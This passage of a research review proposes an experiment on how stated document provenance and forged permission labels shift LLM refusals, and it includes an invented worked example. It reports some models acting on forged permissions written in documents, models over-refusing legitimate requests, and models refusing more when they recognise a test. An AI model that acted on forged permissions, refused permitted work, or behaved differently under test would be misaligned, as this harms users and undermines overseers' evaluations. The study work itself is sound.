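Without labels, ten models passed 5.8% of the pairs, and only by luck, because the two versions of each pair looked identical. With author labels and a list of what the user was allowed to do, they passed 49%. The labels mostly prevented wrong actions, and the models still failed more than a third of the legitimate requests in every condition. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures and found that in 22% the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning authorization.

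Some models also acted on forged labels, which were false sources or permissions written in the document itself. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 acted on 9 of 15 false permissions.

Models can evidently use provenance labels, at least when the system prompt explains the labels and tells the model to refuse unverified instructions. But these pairs test how well an agent decides whether to act on an instruction, not whether to repeat something dangerous.

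Other tests vary what users say about themselves. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave five models security tasks with an opening line in which the user claimed to be, for example, a student or a professional hired to test a client's defences. Three models hardly changed their responses. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without such a line and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the claim. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the line, but the line made it less willing to help with safe ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes the reverse test, in which researchers removed words such as "authorized" from security requests and kept the technical content.

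*Whose Facts Win?* also varies the publisher, using conflicting facts, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) independently varies a news outlet's brand and the quality of the article. In the second study, the brand influenced models' credibility ratings about 1.8 times as much as the content did. Both studies measure what models believe rather than what they refuse.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* varies what the documents contain but not where they come from, and it doesn't pair its harmful questions with harmless ones on the same subjects.

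### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal that nobody has run. It combines the content conditions of *RAG-Safety-Bench* with labels like those in *SudoBench*.

| What varies | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Request | Harmful, or a harmless twin on the same subject |
| Document | None, random, on-topic, or answer-bearing |
| Stated provenance | The user's unpublished notes, the operator's unpublished manual, a public web page, a leaked file that was never public, or unknown |
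| Task | Answer the request, summarise the relevant part of the document, or check that part's facts |

A missing document has no provenance and can't be summarised or checked, so 46 conditions remain for each kind of request. With 200 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each, each model would write 18,400 replies.

A harmful request and its harmless twin should come with the same documents, so that the documents can't be the reason for any difference in refusals. For example, both could include an article that explains how burglars open a certain lock and how to tell that someone has done so. The harmful request would ask how to open the lock, and the harmless twin would ask how to tell whether a burglar has opened it.

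The instruction should be the same in every condition and let the model use both the documents and its own knowledge. Only the label should change with provenance, so the passage has to stay in the same part of the context. A smaller follow-up could put the passages where real systems put them, in the user's message, the operator's instructions or a tool's output.

The labels also have to separate the effect of who supplied a document from the effect of whether it was published. The user's notes and the operator's manual are both unpublished, so comparing them isolates the effect of the supplier. The same search tool returns the public page and the leaked file, so comparing those isolates the effect of publication. An extra comparison would vary whether the operator says it approved its documents for this use or says nobody reviewed them.

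The three explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | Implied authorization | Publication as licence | Plain weakening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's manual or user's notes | Fewer refusals with the manual | No difference | No difference |
| Operator's documents approved or unreviewed | Fewer refusals when approved | No difference | No difference |
| Public page or leaked file | Little difference | Fewer refusals with the public page | No difference |
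| Public page with the answer or merely on-topic | Little difference | Fewer refusals when the page has the answer | Depends on how closely each page matches the request |
| Where harmful details come from | Document or model | Mostly the document | Document or model |

The unknown source is a baseline for separating two reasons a model might refuse more often with a leaked file than with a public page. If the model refuses because leaking is wrong, the leaked file should produce more refusals than the unknown source, and the public page should produce about as many as the unknown source. If the model treats publication as permission, the public page should produce fewer refusals than the unknown source.

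Several causes could act together, each adding its own shift in the threshold, c. Documents from an unknown source might raise c somewhat, and an operator's label might raise it further. Researchers should compare these effects in c rather than in percentages, because the same shift in c changes the refusal rate less when that rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

### Scoring the replies

Researchers would calculate d′ and c for each condition from how often the model refuses harmful requests and their twins. This works only for requests that the model should refuse regardless of provenance. Where provenance should change the response, as when a user pastes a passage for translation, pairs scored like those in *SudoBench* are better.

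The scoring also has to separate refusals from replies where the model lacks the information to answer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that operate phones, labelling their actions as safe, unsafe or a failure of ability. Two human experts agreed on 85% of a representative sample. Some replies will fit both descriptions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Gemma-3 declined one question both because the documents didn't cover it and because the subject was unethical. Researchers could calculate d′ and c twice, once counting uninformed replies as refusals and once not, and trust only the conclusions that hold both times.

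Measuring how much harmful detail comes from the document is harder. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model can write the same text whether it reads a fact in its context or remembers it. This isn't a problem with on-topic documents, because any harmful detail that answers the request must come from the model.

Researchers could plant errors in answer-bearing documents to test where the details in a reply come from. If the article on locks names the wrong tool, a reply that repeats the error took the detail from the article, while in a reply that names the right tool, the model supplied it. The planted errors also make the fact-checking task useful, because a model that corrects the tool has improved a burglar's instructions. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid improving dangerous material in this way, even when the user supplies the text.

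Finally, researchers need to know whether the model registered the labels. Plain weakening predicts that provenance makes no difference, but a model that never registered the labels would produce the same result. In separate runs, researchers could give the model two documents with different labels, then show it statements from the first, the second or neither, and ask where each came from. They could then use Batchelder and Riefer's statistical model to estimate d, the chance that the language model knows the source of a statement it recognises, separately from its guessing. The free software package *TreeBUGS* fits such models.

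In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) found strong guessing biases in language models. Six models were given word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word, and later had to say who had supplied it. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words and 38% of their own. One version of Gemma 3 got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs because it strongly favoured answering "the user".

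### A worked example

This table shows invented results for one model doing the answering task with on-topic documents, on 200 harmful requests and their 200 twins.

| Stated provenance | Harmful requests refused | Harmless twins refused | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No document | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Unknown | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| User's notes | 79% | 5% | 2.45 | 0.42 |
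| Operator's manual | 64% | 2% | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Public web page | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Leaked file | 81% | 5% | 2.52 | 0.38 |

Since d′ hardly changes, the shift is in the threshold, c. A document from an unknown source raises c by 0.40, and the user's notes, the public page and the leaked file raise it by about as much. The operator's manual raises it by 0.43 more than the user's notes do.

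With 200 requests of each kind, chance could produce a difference in c of up to about 0.3 between two conditions. The operator's effect is larger than that. The public page and the leaked file differ by only 0.02, so there is no sign that publication matters, although the test could have missed an effect of 0.2.

Suppose the source test gives a d of 0.85, meaning the model usually matched each label to the right document. It then had enough information to treat the public page and the leaked file differently, but it didn't. We would conclude that implied authorization causes about half of the shift with the operator's manual, and that publication as licence causes little or none.

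Plain weakening could explain at most the other half, 0.40. It may explain less, because a model might assume that the operator had approved a document with no stated source. The extra comparison would help separate these explanations. If c for the operator's manual fell from 0.85 to about 0.40 when the operator said that nobody had reviewed its documents, the remaining 0.40 would probably be plain weakening. If c fell close to zero, the model had probably been assuming approval.

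### Judges that disagree

Automatic safety judges often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma had lower kappas with the other two, 0.47 and 0.48.

The disagreement depends heavily on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged 4.2% of replies about cyberattacks and Llama Guard flagged 24.0%, but ShieldGemma flagged more of the replies about explosives (33.8% against 25.0%). A judge's leniency should largely cancel out between conditions if it stays constant, but if an official-looking label made the judge more lenient, that bias would look like an effect of provenance. Researchers should therefore give the judge the request and the reply without the label, and have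 it record only what the reply contains. They can then apply the rule about provenance themselves.

Refusals are easier to judge than harm. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal scores (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on scores for harmful compliance in borderline cases (0.356). A test of provenance judgement should therefore base its main conclusions on refusals, and people should check a sample of the harm verdicts.

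### Models that recognise a test

Models may refuse more often when their written reasoning mentions a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

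Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since a blatantly harmful request is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks about testing into the model's reasoning, which changed how often it refused. But their results section and discussion give opposite directions for the effect, so it is unclear which kind of remark made the model comply more.

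In the proposed experiment, the model's recognizing that it is being tested matters most if it happens more often under some labels than others. A file marked "leaked" may look staged when a web page doesn't. That suspicion could raise refusals, and researchers could mistake the increase for an effect of publication. They should compare how often the model mentions a test under each label, and use labels copied from real products.

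Discarding replies that mention a test isn't enough. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to behave differently in tests, and a difference remained after they removed every detected mention of testing. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that test recognition and refusal partly share internal mechanisms in one model, and that the model's written remarks about being tested explain little of the link.

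### Access to commercial models

*RAG-Safety-Bench* left out commercial models because its questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and the researchers didn't want to be banned. They asked the companies' own researchers to run the benchmark and publish the results. Other researchers have risked a ban or used milder questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three frontier models on public benchmark requests.

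Even with permission, outsiders may measure the provider's filters instead of the model. Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from commercial models, 99.5% came from content filters or an automatic switch to another model. Only the developer can turn these off and test the model alone.

Open models avoid that problem but may refuse too few requests for a test to be informative. Three recent open models, each given 1,290 security requests, refused none, five and ten of them, so researchers would have to choose subjects that each model still refuses.

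### Deciding when provenance should matter

Unlike testing the explanations, scoring a model's judgement requires deciding what the model ought to do in each case, and people will disagree about that. In *CyberDualEval*, three security experts rated on a four-point scale how far a correct answer would take someone towards a working attack. Two experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on safe versus risky 82.4% of the time.

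People will probably find it harder to agree on whether provenance should change a response, because that also depends on how easily the user could have found the document and who else might be asking. Limiting the judgement to yes or no would help. Before seeing any replies, several people could separately decide whether the model should answer each version in a pair. They should include people who do this work, such as moderators, editors and security staff.

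Pairs on which nearly all raters agree can have a right answer. Dropping the pairs they disagree on would make the test easier than real use, so researchers could instead compare the model's answer rate on those pairs with the share of raters who thought it should answer. If 60% of raters would give a moderator a full translation of a threat, a model that always refuses is probably too strict, even though no single reply can be marked wrong.
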